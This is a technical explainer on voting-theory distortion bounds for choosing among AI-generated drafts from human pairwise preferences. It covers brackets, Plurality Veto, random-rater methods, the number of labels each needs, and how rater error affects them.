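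The bracket's results don't show which case applies. Sixteen excellent drafts and sixteen useless ones can produce the same votes, so the company has to find out another way, such as by asking a sample of users to score the winner on its own.

This also affects how many drafts to write. Adding 16 more can only lower the cost of the best draft, but it raises the factor from 9 to 11, so the guaranteed cost improves only if the best draft's cost falls by more than 2/11, or about 18%.

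| Responses | Factor | Drop in the best cost needed for a better guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 → 8 | 5 → 7 | 29% |
| 8 → 16 | 7 → 9 | 22% |
| 16 → 32 | 9 → 11 | 18% |
| 32 → 64 | 11 → 13 | 15% |

Whether the drop is that large depends on how much the users disagree. Suppose first that each new draft's average dissatisfaction is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The best of m drafts then has an expected average dissatisfaction of 100/(m + 1), which is 5.9 for 16 drafts and 3.0 for 32. That is a drop of 48%, and the guarantee improves from 53 to 33.

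Suppose half of the users want three lines, half want every step, and these two ideals are 20 apart. For one user from each group, the distances to any draft add up to at least 20, so no draft can average less than 10. If the drafts' averages are spread evenly between 10 and 20, the best draft's expected average is 10.6 with 16 drafts and 10.3 with 32. Doubling the number of drafts lowers the best average by less than 3% but worsens the guarantee from 95 to 113. The winner may still be better with 32 drafts, since the guarantee describes only the worst case.

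### Measuring benefit instead of distance

An alternative is to drop the shared space and give each rater a utility for each response, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the rater benefits from it. This accommodates both the users who care only about length and those who care only about accuracy. Distortion is then the highest attainable average utility divided by the average utility of the chosen response.

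If people always vote for the response with the higher utility, this version gives very poor guarantees. Even under the common restriction that each rater's utilities add up to 1, the best deterministic rule has a distortion that grows with the square of the number of responses, as Anshelevich and colleagues recount in their survey, and a bracket's distortion has no finite bound. Suppose 500 users benefit only from draft b and 500 only from draft c, but all of them rank draft x second, though it is useless to them. One more user benefits only from x. Then x beats both b and c by 501 votes to 500 and wins any bracket, although b would have benefited 500 times as many people. If we count dissatisfaction as 1 minus utility, the totals are 1,000 for x and 501 for b, a ratio of only about 2. These numbers satisfy the triangle inequality, so the theorem covers this case, but the failure is not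 serious by its measure.

Gölz and colleagues assume instead that choices are noisy, following the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with utilities u(x) and u(y) votes for x with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

The parameter β sets how reliably votes follow utilities. With β = 5, a rater who gains 1 from the better response votes for it 99% of the time, and one who gains 0.1 does so 62% of the time. The share of votes therefore partly reflects how much people care. In the example with draft x, the users who want c would now split about evenly between b and x, and b would win with about 75% of the votes.

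Some information is still lost, because a gain ten times as large moves the vote share only about four times as much. Gölz and colleagues show what this costs. With β = 5, let about 25 of 1,000 users gain 1 from a special draft and nothing from the rest, while the other 975 gain nothing from the special draft and 0.01 from each of the rest. Every pair of drafts then ties, so a rule that asks each user for one comparison can only guess which draft is special. Yet the special draft's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other. With many drafts, no such rule can guarantee a distortion below

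$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.53 for β = 5. A rule called maximal lotteries, which may pick its winner at random from several responses, reaches this limit exactly. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that Copeland's rule is at most twice as bad, or 5.07 for β = 5. Neither bound depends on the number of responses, but both grow with β and become infinite as the noise disappears.

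An inequality from Gölz and colleagues gives a rough limit on how much worse a bracket's winner can be than the best draft. When β = 5, if draft x gets at least half of the expected votes against draft y, then y's average utility is at most 2.53 times x's. With 16 drafts, a chain of wins from the winner to the best draft has at most four links, so multiplying the bounds gives a factor of about 41. That may be far too pessimistic, as multiplication was for distances.

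The ratio of two drafts' utilities can also differ greatly from the ratio of their dissatisfaction. If the best draft has an average utility of 0.95 and the winner has 0.60, the utility ratio is about 1.6, while the dissatisfaction ratio, 0.40 to 0.05, is 8. The dissatisfaction ratio is the stricter test when good drafts are available, and the utility ratio is stricter when all the drafts are poor.

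Gölz and colleagues mainly study training a model, which has to stay close to its starting point while it learns from the votes. They prove that under this constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, while a method based on maximal lotteries still meets the bound given above. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential growth to training data that differ from the responses the starting model would produce. They show that without this mismatch, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β.

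## How many human labels the guarantee needs

The factor of 9 for 16 drafts assumes that the company knows which draft most of its 200,000 users prefer in every match. Asking all of them about all 15 matches would take 3 million labels. Asking a random sample would take far fewer, but the guarantee would then hold only with high probability or on average. For now, we assume that raters always vote for the draft they prefer, so the only risk is an unrepresentative sample.

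### A random sample for each match

For each match, the company draws k users at random, and the draft with more votes advances. The less popular draft can win by luck, but a large upset is unlikely. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample can stray from the population, a response with a true share below ½ − δ wins with probability at most

$$e^{-2k\delta^2}$$

A bracket has m − 1 matches, so the chance of at least one such upset is at most m − 1 times this. To keep that chance below η, the company needs

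$$k \ge \frac{\ln\left((m-1)/\eta\right)}{2\delta^2}$$

raters per match. Every match winner then has a true share of at least ½ − δ, with probability at least 1 − η. Kempe's lemma then limits the distortion for 16 drafts to 4/(½ − δ) + 1. The table uses η = 5%.

| δ | Lowest true share of a match winner | Raters per match | Labels | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 1,141 | 17,115 | 9.9 |
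| 0.1 | 40% | 286 | 4,290 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 72 | 1,080 | 14.3 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 32 | 480 | 21 |

The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so the same samples would be enough for 200 million users. Doubling the precision by halving δ takes four times as many raters. Increasing confidence takes fewer extra raters. At δ = 0.1, cutting the risk from 5% to 0.1% raises the number of raters per match only from 286 to 481.

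A budget of 600 labels allows 40 raters per match, which gives a factor of 18.2 with 95% probability. With fewer than 12 raters per match, δ would exceed one half, so the formula gives no guarantee at this confidence level. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover panels of three, which real projects use.

The calculation also somewhat overestimates the number of raters needed. It guards against an error in any of the 15 matches, but only one match in each round can remove the best draft or the draft that has taken its place. Which draft is best doesn't depend on the votes, so the company can use the number of rounds, 4, in the formula instead of the number of matches, 15. At δ = 0.1, that lowers the requirement to 220 raters per match, or 3,300 labels in total. With 256 drafts, which take eight rounds, the requirement would be 254 raters per match.

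### New raters in each round

The formula requires a new sample of raters in each round. A draft may have won its first match because the sample happened to contain many of its supporters, and the same people would favour it again in the second round.

Within a round, the same people can vote in every match, because the bracket fixes the pairings before they answer. One group of 286 raters could judge all eight first-round matches, a second group the next four, and so on. The company would still collect 4,290 labels, but from 1,144 people instead of 4,290. Ebadian and colleagues use this arrangement in one of their procedures.

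If the company keeps one panel throughout, that panel must be reliable on all 120 possible pairs. Replacing 15 with 120 in the formula gives 390 raters at δ = 0.1, or 5,850 labels per bracket.

This panel can also find a king, which is a draft that beats every other draft either directly or through a third draft. If the true shares are at least 40%, Kempe's lemma limits a king's distortion to 2/0.4 + 1 = 6. On average, the random procedure for finding a king takes fewer than 30 matches, so the panel would give fewer than 11,700 labels. That is about twice the work of running a bracket, and it lowers the limit on distortion from 11 to 6.

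### Close matches

A sample large enough for this guarantee may still be far too small to identify the winner of a close match. By the same formula, detecting a 50.1% majority with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million labels for a single match, which is more than the company's total number of users.

But the company doesn't need to get close matches right. If the draft that advances from each match has a true share of only 49.9%, the factor rises only from 9 to 9.02. Anagnostides and colleagues make this point about sampling in general. The number of raters needed to find a voting rule's true winner depends on the margin of victory, which nobody knows beforehand, but the number needed for low distortion doesn't depend on that margin.

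They also prove that any method needs many raters to give a precise guarantee. Even with two responses, a guarantee of 3 + ε that fails with probability at most η takes at least on the order of ln(1/η)/ε² raters.

For raters who rank all the responses, they give two further results, both with 99% probability:

- Copeland's rule has a distortion of at most 5 + ε with a sample on the order of (log m)/ε² raters.
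- Plurality Matching, the rule with which Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah reached the optimal factor of 3, has a distortion of at most 3 + ε with a sample on the order of m/ε² raters.

These are numbers of raters, and each rater has to give many labels. Ranking 16 responses takes up to 49 comparisons with merge sort, a standard sorting method. Plurality Matching needs the larger sample in this analysis because the sample has to match how the raters' favourites are spread over all m responses, while Copeland's rule needs only the vote between each pair.

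### One random rater per match

At the other extreme, the company could let a single random user decide each match, with a new user every time. The whole bracket would then take 15 labels. Sampling errors would be common, yet the expected distortion is still at most

$$2\lceil \log_2 m\rceil + 1$$

To prove this, follow the place of the best draft, b, through the bracket. Let a be the draft that currently holds this place, so that a starts out as b itself. In each round, a meets another draft c, and a random rater v decides. If v chooses a, nothing changes. If v chooses c, then c is at least as close to v as a is, so d(v,c) ≤ d(v,a). The triangle inequality gives

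$$d(b,c) \le d(b,v)+d(v,c) \le d(b,v)+d(v,a) \le d(b,a)+2\,d(b,v)$$

The last step travels from v to a by way of b. Each round therefore adds at most 2d(b,v) to the distance between b and the draft in its place. Because v is a random rater, the average of d(b,v) is cost(b)/n. After all the rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[d(b,\text{winner})\right] \le 2\lceil \log_2 m\rceil\cdot\frac{\text{cost}(b)}{n}$$

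Every rater can reach the winner by way of b, so the winner's cost is at most cost(b) + n · d(b, winner). Taking the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(\text{winner})\right] \le \left(2\lceil \log_2 m\rceil+1\right)\cdot\text{cost}(b)$$

A bye adds nothing, because *a* keeps its place without a match. For 16 drafts, the factor is 9, the same as when all 200,000 users vote in every match. The full vote takes 3 million labels and guarantees the factor every time, while 15 labels guarantee it only on average.

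The logarithm in this bound cannot be removed, as an example with 16 drafts shows. Suppose that all the raters are at the best draft, b, except for a small share ε. Those raters and all the other drafts are together at a single point, at distance 1 from b. The total distance from the n raters to b is εn, and to any other draft it is (1 − ε)n, which is (1 − ε)/ε times as much. Draft b wins only if all four raters on its path come from the majority, so it loses with probability close to 4ε. When it loses, the distortion is about 1/ε, so losses add about 4 to the expected distortion. As ε shrinks, the expected distortion approaches 1 + 4 = 5, or 1 + log₂ m for m drafts.

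Moving the dissenters halfway towards b increases the distortion. They are now at distance ½ from every draft, and a tiny shift is enough to make them prefer the others. The move halves the raters' total distance from b and hardly changes their total distance from the other drafts, so the ratio becomes 2/ε − 1. The expected distortion then approaches 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 as ε shrinks, so the bound is exact when m is a power of 2. With 1% of the raters halfway, the expected distortion is 8.8.

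### One random rater for the whole bracket

The company could ask one random user to judge all 15 matches, instead of asking 15 people one question each. The winner is then that user's favourite draft. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship. Its expected distortion is at most 3, however many responses there are.

The proof needs only one step of the previous argument. If a is the favourite of a random rater v, then v is at least as close to a as to b, so

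$$d(b,a) \le d(b,v)+d(v,a) \le 2\,d(b,v)$$

The average of the right-hand side is 2 · cost(b)/n, and going through b again gives an expected cost of at most 3 · cost(b). Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, proved the slightly better bound of 3 − 2/n and showed that it is exact. They also showed that the expected distortion is below 2.5 if every rater's favourite is at most half as far away as their second choice.

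So 15 labels from one person give a better guarantee than 15 labels from 15 people. A single rater's choices are consistent, so the winner is at least as close to that rater as b is. With several raters, each may replace the previous rater's choice with a draft further from b. The proof then has to allow for a detour in each round, instead of the single detour it needs with one rater.

This ranking applies to the worst case and can reverse in others. Suppose 70% of the users are at b, and each of the other 15 drafts has 2% of the users at it, all at distance 1 from b and 2 from one another. If one randomly chosen user judges every match, b wins the bracket with probability 70%. If a new random user judges each match, b loses a match only when that user is one of the 2% at its opponent, so it wins all four matches with probability 0.98⁴, or 92%. The users' average distance from any other draft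 is 4.2 times their average distance from b. The expected distortion is therefore 1.96 with one rater for every match and 1.25 with a new rater for each. Using many raters works well here because the users who don't favour b don't agree on an alternative.

More information can't lower the factor of 3 by much. When every rater ranks every response, the best known random rule has an expected distortion of at most 2.1248, and no rule can guarantee less than 2.1126 (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026, *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*).

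### The chance of a very bad winner

A method can do well on average and still occasionally choose a very bad draft. In the example with 1% of the users halfway between b and the other drafts, every other draft is on average 199 times as far from the users as b is. A single random rater chooses one of those drafts 1% of the time. In a tournament with a new rater for each match, b has to win four matches, with a 1% chance of losing each, so the company publishes one of the bad drafts 3.9% of the time.

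We can compare these methods with the sampled bracket by the factor each guarantees with 95% probability. The ratio of costs is never below 1, so if it averages at most 3, it can exceed 41 at most 5% of the time, because being 40 above the minimum with 5% probability already raises the average from 1 to 3. The same reasoning gives 161 for the bracket with one rater per match, compared with 11 for the bracket with 4,290 labels. Actual ratios can come close to these limits. For example, if 5% of the users stand halfway, a single random rater has a 5% chance of picking a draft that costs 39 times as much as b.

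Fain, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Random Dictators with a Random Referee*, reduce this risk by adding two more raters. In their method, Random Referee, two random raters each pick a favourite, and a third random rater chooses between the two favourites. For 16 drafts, this takes 15 + 15 + 1 = 31 labels. In the 1% example, a bad draft now wins only if at least two of the three raters are dissenters, which happens 0.03% of the time.

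Fain and colleagues measure the risk by averaging the square of the ratio of costs, which gives much more weight to rare, very bad outcomes. They prove that this average is at most 21. Raters u and v name favourites, and w is the referee. Z is a rater's distance from b, μ is the average of Z over all raters, and D is the distance from b to the winner.

A rater's favourite is at most 2Z from b, as in the proof for a single rater. The winner is one of the two favourites, so D ≤ 2 max(Z_u, Z_v). A good referee also limits the damage if one of the two is far from b. Suppose u is the closer one. If w chooses u's favourite, D is at most 2Z_u. If w chooses v's favourite, that draft is no further from w than u's favourite is, which is at most Z_w + 2Z_u. Going from b to w and on to the winner then gives D ≤ 2(Z_w + Z_u). In either case,

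$$D \le 2\left(Z_w+\min(Z_u,Z_v)\right)$$

The winner's average distance from the raters is at most μ + D, and the square of this is μ² + 2μD + D². The first limit gives D ≤ 2(Z_u + Z_v), which averages 4μ, so the middle term averages at most 8μ². Multiplying the two limits gives

$$D^2 \le 4\max(Z_u,Z_v)\left(Z_w+\min(Z_u,Z_v)\right) \le 4\left(Z_uZ_w+Z_vZ_w+Z_uZ_v\right)$$

The raters are drawn independently, so each product averages μ², and D² averages at most 12μ². The total is (1 + 8 + 12)μ² = 21μ², where μ is b's average cost.

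The expected distortion is therefore at most √21, or 4.58. This is higher than the 3 for a single random rater, but large ratios are much rarer with Random Referee. With 95% probability the ratio is at most √(21/0.05), or 20.5. The sampled bracket needs 480 labels for a similar guarantee. At 99.9% probability, Random Referee's limit rises to 145, while the bracket can still guarantee a factor of 21 with 54 raters per match, or 810 labels in total. Random Referee is therefore attractive when labels are scarce and a moderate risk is acceptable.

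The guarantee depends on the question put to the referee. Suppose 1,000 raters each have a different one of 1,000 drafts as their favourite. A rule that uses only their favourites must give at least one draft a chance of 1 in 1,000 or more. That draft may be far from everyone except its one supporter, while the other 999 raters and their drafts are all close together. Its total distance from the raters is then about 999 times that of the best draft, and the square of this ratio averages at least 998 over the rule's random choices. Fain and colleagues prove that the worst-case average grows with the number of responses for every such rule, even one that uses every rater's favourite. Random Referee keeps the average squared ratio to at most 21 for any number of responses.

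A simpler way to reduce the risk is to use three raters per match in an ordinary bracket. In the 1% example, b loses a match only if at least two of its three raters are dissenters. The chance of a bad winner falls from 3.9% to about 0.12%, and the bracket uses 45 labels.

### When every user answers a few questions

A company with active users might instead ask each of them a few questions. Ebadian and colleagues prove that if each rater answers t pairwise questions, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below m/t − 1, whichever questions it asks.

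With one question per user, the company has 200,000 labels. Each label involves two drafts, so a draft appears in 25,000 labels on average, and at least one draft, x, appears in no more than that. Suppose it is exactly 25,000. The other 175,000 users have given no opinion on x. Put the 25,000 at distance 1 from every draft. Two arrangements of the others fit all the answers:

- The 175,000 are at x, and at distance 2 from the 15 other drafts.
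- The 175,000 are at the 15 other drafts, and at distance 2 from x.

If the company publishes x, the second arrangement gives x a cost of 2 × 175,000 + 25,000 = 375,000, which is 15 times the cost of 25,000 for each of the others. If it publishes another draft, the first arrangement makes that draft's cost 15 times that of x. The argument depends only on the total number of labels. With 4,290 labels from users chosen in advance, no rule could guarantee a factor below about 745.

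The sampled bracket gets a factor of 11 from the same number of labels because it draws its raters at random. In the lower-bound example, the only users who compared x with anything are the ones who don't care. To build that example, we have to know who answers which question before we place the users. If the users' preferences are already settled when the company draws its raters, about seven in eight of those who judge x will have a strong opinion about it. The sample can still be unrepresentative, so the guarantee holds with only 95% probability.

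Without random sampling, the best possible distortion falls as the number of questions per user rises. For m responses and t questions per user, Ebadian and colleagues' rule has a distortion of at most 8⌈(m − 1)/t⌉ + 1, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The rule divides the users into groups, and each group chooses among t + 1 responses and passes its winner on to the next. With five questions per user, the company would need three groups. The first would choose from six drafts, and the other two would each compare the previous winner with five new ones. The formula gives a distortion of 25, but 12 of that allows for rounding in small groups. For groups as large as the company's, the proof gives about 13.

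With m − 1 questions per user, one group is enough. The rule is then a version of Plurality Veto that visits each user only once:

1. The first half of the users, rounded up if the total is odd, each name their favourite draft, which receives a point.
2. The next users, one fewer than in the first group, each take a point from the draft they like least among those that still have points.
3. The last draft with a point wins.

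With the company's numbers, 100,000 users each give a point, 99,999 each take one away, and one does neither, so one point remains. Finding a favourite or least favourite among 16 drafts takes at most 15 comparisons.

The distortion of this rule is at most 5. Let a be the winner. Pair each user i who took a point from some draft c with a user j who had given c a point. Since a still had a point at the time, i likes a at least as much as c. Since c is j's favourite, j likes c at least as much as b. Therefore

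$$d(a,b) \le d(i,a)+d(i,b) \le d(i,c)+d(i,b) \le 2\,d(i,b)+d(b,c) \le 2\,d(i,b)+2\,d(j,b)$$

Response a is a favourite of the one user whose point was never taken, so d(a,b) is at most twice that user's distance from b. The pairs and this user form at least n/2 separate groups. Adding up their inequalities gives (n/2) · d(a,b) ≤ 2 · cost(b), so n · d(a,b) ≤ 4 · cost(b), and the cost of a is at most 5 · cost(b).

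Plurality Veto asks each user no more questions than a bracket in which everyone votes in every match. Both take up to 3 million labels, but Plurality Veto guarantees a factor of 5 and the bracket only 9. With 256 drafts, Plurality Veto's factor is still 5, while the bracket's is 17. The bracket also needs every user to come back for each round, while Plurality Veto can finish with one user before starting with the next. If the company can ask every user about m − 1 questions, the worst-case guarantee gives it no reason to choose a bracket.

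A second visit lowers the factor further. In the original Plurality Veto, by Kızılkaya and Kempe, every user gives a point and takes one away. This guarantees a factor of 3 but requires up to 30 questions per user for 16 drafts. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (Frank and Peters, 2026) replaces the second step with approval voting. After a poll of everyone's favourites, each user approves drafts from the top of their ranking until the approved drafts include the favourites of at least 38.2% of users. The draft with the most approvals wins, and the factor is 4.24.

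### A small random panel

Plurality Veto also works with a random panel in place of the whole population. The proof above then shows that d(a,b) is at most four times the panel's average distance from b. The expected value of this average is cost(b)/n, so the expected distortion is at most 5 for a panel of any size. A panel of 19 would give at most 285 labels. In the example with dissenters halfway, a bad draft could win only if at least 10 of the 19 were dissenters.

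*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) shows that a larger random panel, on the order of ln(m/ε)/ε² people, is enough for an expected distortion of 3 + ε if its members rank the responses and use a rule with a distortion factor of 3. The panel grows only with the logarithm of m, as in the result for Copeland's rule. This guarantee holds on average, whereas the earlier one for Plurality Matching holds with 99% probability.

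They also calculate how much of the loss comes from using a panel instead of all users. If the panel's members could report their exact distances and choose the draft with the lowest total, then by their formula, 99 random users would be enough to keep the chosen draft's expected total distance from all users within twice the lowest possible for 16 drafts, and 423 would keep it within 1.5 times. If the company picked a small panel by a fixed rule instead of at random, the factor could be close to 5 even with exact distances, because the panel might differ from everyone else.

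| Procedure for 16 drafts | Labels | Distortion at most | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket, all 200,000 users vote in every match | 3 million | 9 | Always |
| Single-visit Plurality Veto, all users | up to 3 million | 5 | Always |
| Bracket, 286 random raters per match | 4,290 | 11 | With 95% probability |
| Bracket, 72 random raters per match | 1,080 | 14.3 | With 95% probability |
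| King chosen by a random panel of 390 | fewer than 11,700 on average | 6 | With 95% probability |
| Plurality Matching, random sample | rankings from on the order of m/ε² raters | 3 + ε | With 99% probability |
| Bracket, one random rater per match | 15 | 9 | On average |
| Bracket, one random rater for all matches | 15 | 3 | On average |
| Random Referee | 31 | 4.58 | On average |
| Single-visit Plurality Veto, random panel of 19 | up to 285 | 5 | On average |

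## Random errors and how repeated votes correct them

The label counts so far hold only if users always vote for the draft they prefer. Real users skim, lose concentration or click the wrong button. If they make such errors at random and independently of one another, extra votes cancel them out. The number of extra votes the company needs depends on how often its users err. This error rate is hard to measure because two people who vote differently may want different things.

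### Disagreement and error

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes unwanted variation that hides an item's true label (noise) from disagreement that comes from the nature of the task (signal). In the voting theory, differences in taste are signal. If 60% of users prefer draft 11 to draft 3 and the rest prefer draft 3, neither group is mistaken. Standard preference training instead treats different people's votes as noisy estimates of a single preference, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out.

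Agreement rates between raters reflect both noise and signal. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the 5,651 pairs. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two raters agreed on 65.1% of pairs of dialogues, excluding ties. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), raters could answer "no preference", and two raters gave the same answer for 59% of 720 pairs. The figure is 81% if "no preference" counts as agreeing with either choice.

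Many disagreements between raters involve someone who sees little difference between the responses. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements were between a rater who called a tie and one who picked a winner. When a project forbids ties, raters who see little difference have to pick a response anyway, and their choices may be close to random.

An agreement rate alone can't show how much of the disagreement is error. Suppose 80% of labels favour draft 11 over draft 3. This could happen because every user prefers draft 11 but errs one time in five, or because 80% of users prefer draft 11, 20% prefer draft 3, and nobody errs. Either way, two random users agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Draft 11 is better for everyone in the first case, but in the second its cost could be as much as 1.5 times that of draft 3.

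Asking the same users again distinguishes the two cases, because their two answers would match 68% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, reviewed language processing research and found that studies rarely report whether raters give the same answer when asked again. In their own experiments on four tasks, raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

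In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The scale included "about the same", so some of the changed answers may have been switches to a tie rather than to the other response.

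Asking raters to explain their choices is a poor substitute for asking them to choose again. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between model responses and then justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. In 91% of these cases, the person did not object. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence of a firm preference. The result doesn't prove that people chose at random, because they may have missed the swap after forgetting which response they chose.

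*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that repeat questions are a more accurate way to estimate a rater's quality than an expert's opinion over a wide range of sample sizes. This is especially true when opinion on a pair is evenly split, because the expert's choice is then just one more preference.

Some of the disagreement depends on the instructions. Raters for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that judge responses about images, received new instructions to look for omissions and focus on major errors. The share of comparisons without disagreement then rose from 63% to 75%. Telling users what to look for may reduce their mistakes, but it may also replace their own preferences with the company's, so the company should be careful with such instructions.

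### A constant error rate

The simplest model gives every label the same chance q of going against the rater's own preference, with q below one half. If a draft has a true share p, it receives the votes of its supporters who don't err and of its opponents who do. Its expected share of labels is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q = q+(1-2q)p$$

If each vote has a q = 20% chance of being flipped, a true share of 60% becomes 56%, and a true share of 90% becomes 74%. The distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2q, but the majority stays on the same side, so the true majority still wins with enough votes.

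A sample has to detect a smaller margin, and halving the margin takes four times as many raters. Errors therefore multiply the number of raters by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2q)^2}$$

If all disagreement is error, this factor can be calculated from the agreement rate. Two raters who share a preference agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is A = (1 − q)² + q². Then 2A − 1 = (1 − 2q)², and the factor is 1/(2A − 1). At an agreement rate of 73%, the factor is about 2.2, so each match needs about 620 raters instead of the 286 that limited the bracket's factor to 11.

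| Agreement rate | Error rate, if all disagreement is error | Factor | Raters per match | Labels for 15 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 286 | 4,290 |
| 80% | 11.3% | 1.67 | 476 | 7,140 |
| 73% | 16.1% | 2.17 | 620 | 9,300 |
| 71.4% | 17.3% | 2.34 | 667 | 10,005 |
| 65.1% | 22.5% | 3.31 | 945 | 14,175 |

These figures are upper limits, because some of the disagreement between raters comes from differences in taste. The calculation should instead use self-agreement, S, the chance that a rater gives the same answer twice. By the same steps, the factor is 1/(2S − 1). Suppose two users agree 60% of the time, and a user repeats their own earlier answer 75% of the time. The company then needs twice as many raters, rather than the five times as many it would calculate from the 60% figure.

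The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean an error rate of 20% and a factor of 2.8, or 793 raters per match. But it comes from only 75 comparisons, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which puts the factor between 1.7 and 7. Self-agreement can also overstate people's reliability if they remember their first answer, or understate it if they have changed their minds.

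The company should use repeat questions only to measure errors and spend the rest of its budget on new raters. A second answer from the same user averages out that user's mistakes, but it doesn't make the sample more representative. If 60% of users truly prefer one response and each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, asking 143 users twice gives an estimate with 35% more variance than asking 286 users once.

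Small panels correct some errors too. Suppose draft b must win four matches and all users prefer it to every other draft, but each label is wrong 20% of the time.

| Raters per match | Labels | Chance that b loses a given match | Chance that b wins the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20% | 41% |
| 3 | 45 | 10.4% | 64% |
| 5 | 75 | 5.8% | 79% |
| 11 | 165 | 1.2% | 95% |

### Why the average guarantee fails

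With faultless raters, 15 labels were enough to keep the expected distortion at 9 or less. Any constant error rate above zero destroys this guarantee. In the earlier example where a share ε of the raters stand with all the other drafts and the rest stand at b, any other draft costs (1 − ε)/ε times as much as b. Draft b loses its first match with probability at least q, so

$$\text{expected distortion}\ \ge\ q\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ \longrightarrow\ \infty\quad\text{as } \varepsilon\to 0$$

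The argument holds for any fixed number of raters. If k people decide each match, the probability that everyone at b errs at once is at least q^k, and the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. The expected distortion is therefore unbounded even when all 200,000 users vote, although the outcome that makes it unbounded will never happen in practice.

A guarantee that holds with a stated probability is therefore more useful than an average. If all the users vote in every match and err 20% of the time, each winner has a true share of at least 49.3% with 95% probability. By Kempe's lemma, the factor for 16 drafts then rises only from 9 to 9.1.

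Repeated votes correct errors only if the errors don't lean towards either response. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* casts doubt on this assumption. It reports that removing the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would bring verdicts closer to even but would rarely reverse a clear one. The paper concludes that the inconsistency is biased in one direction, and adding votes doesn't correct an error that raters share.

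### Knockouts with one true order of quality

Research on noisy sorting assumes instead that the responses have one true order of quality and that each label is a noisy indication of it. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) introduces a tournament called Knockout for this setting.

Define the margin of one response over another as the chance that a label favours it, minus one half. Take any three responses x, y and z, in order from best to worst. Knockout's guarantee needs two conditions:

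- Strong stochastic transitivity: x's margin over z is at least as large as x's margin over y and y's margin over z.
- The stochastic triangle inequality: x's margin over z is no larger than the other two margins added together.

For example, if 60% of labels favour x over y and 70% favour y over z, then between 70% and 80% must favour x over z. The Bradley–Terry model meets both conditions when all raters share the same utilities.

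The user chooses a tolerance τ and a failure probability η. With probability at least 1 − η, Knockout returns a response that would receive at least a ½ − τ share of labels against the best one. It pairs the responses at random and collects several labels for each match. The best response may lose to one that is almost as good, which may then lose to another that is slightly worse. By the triangle inequality, the overall loss is at most the sum of these small losses, so that sum must stay within τ.

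Knockout allows larger losses in early rounds, which have the most matches, and requires more precision in later ones. In round i, it allows a loss of about 0.26τ/2^(i/3) and a failure probability of η/2^i. Over all rounds, the allowed losses add up to at most τ and the failure probabilities to at most η.

Each round's tolerance is 1.26 times smaller than the previous one's, so each match needs about 1.59 times as many labels, plus a few for the stricter failure probability. But there are only half as many matches, so the total for the round usually falls. The totals shrink quickly enough that their sum grows only in proportion to the number of responses:

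$$O\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\eta}\right)$$

The O notation omits a constant factor. Falahatgar and colleagues note that no method can reduce the number of labels by more than a constant factor, and that the best earlier method needed more labels by a factor of about log m. They also allow a weaker form of transitivity, in which x's margin over z can be as small as 1/γ times the larger of the other two margins. The number of labels then grows with γ², which the formula above treats as a constant.

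For the company's 16 drafts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points and a failure probability of 5%, their formulas give these maximums:

| Round | Matches | Tolerance, in points | Labels per match | Labels in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.1 | 5,100 | 41,200 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 9,500 | 37,900 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 17,100 | 34,200 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 30,400 | 30,400 |

The total is about 144,000 labels, compared with 4,290 for the sampled bracket. In practice Knockout needs fewer, because it stops a match once the result is clear. If 80% of the labels in a first-round match favour one draft, the match ends after about 66 labels.

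Knockout's schedule saves labels only in large tournaments. For 16 drafts, the company could instead use the same tolerance of 2.5 points in all four rounds. The sampling formula then gives 3,506 raters per match, or about 52,600 labels in total, which is fewer than Knockout's schedule needs. By the same calculation, Knockout's schedule needs fewer labels than equal tolerances when there are 256 or more drafts.

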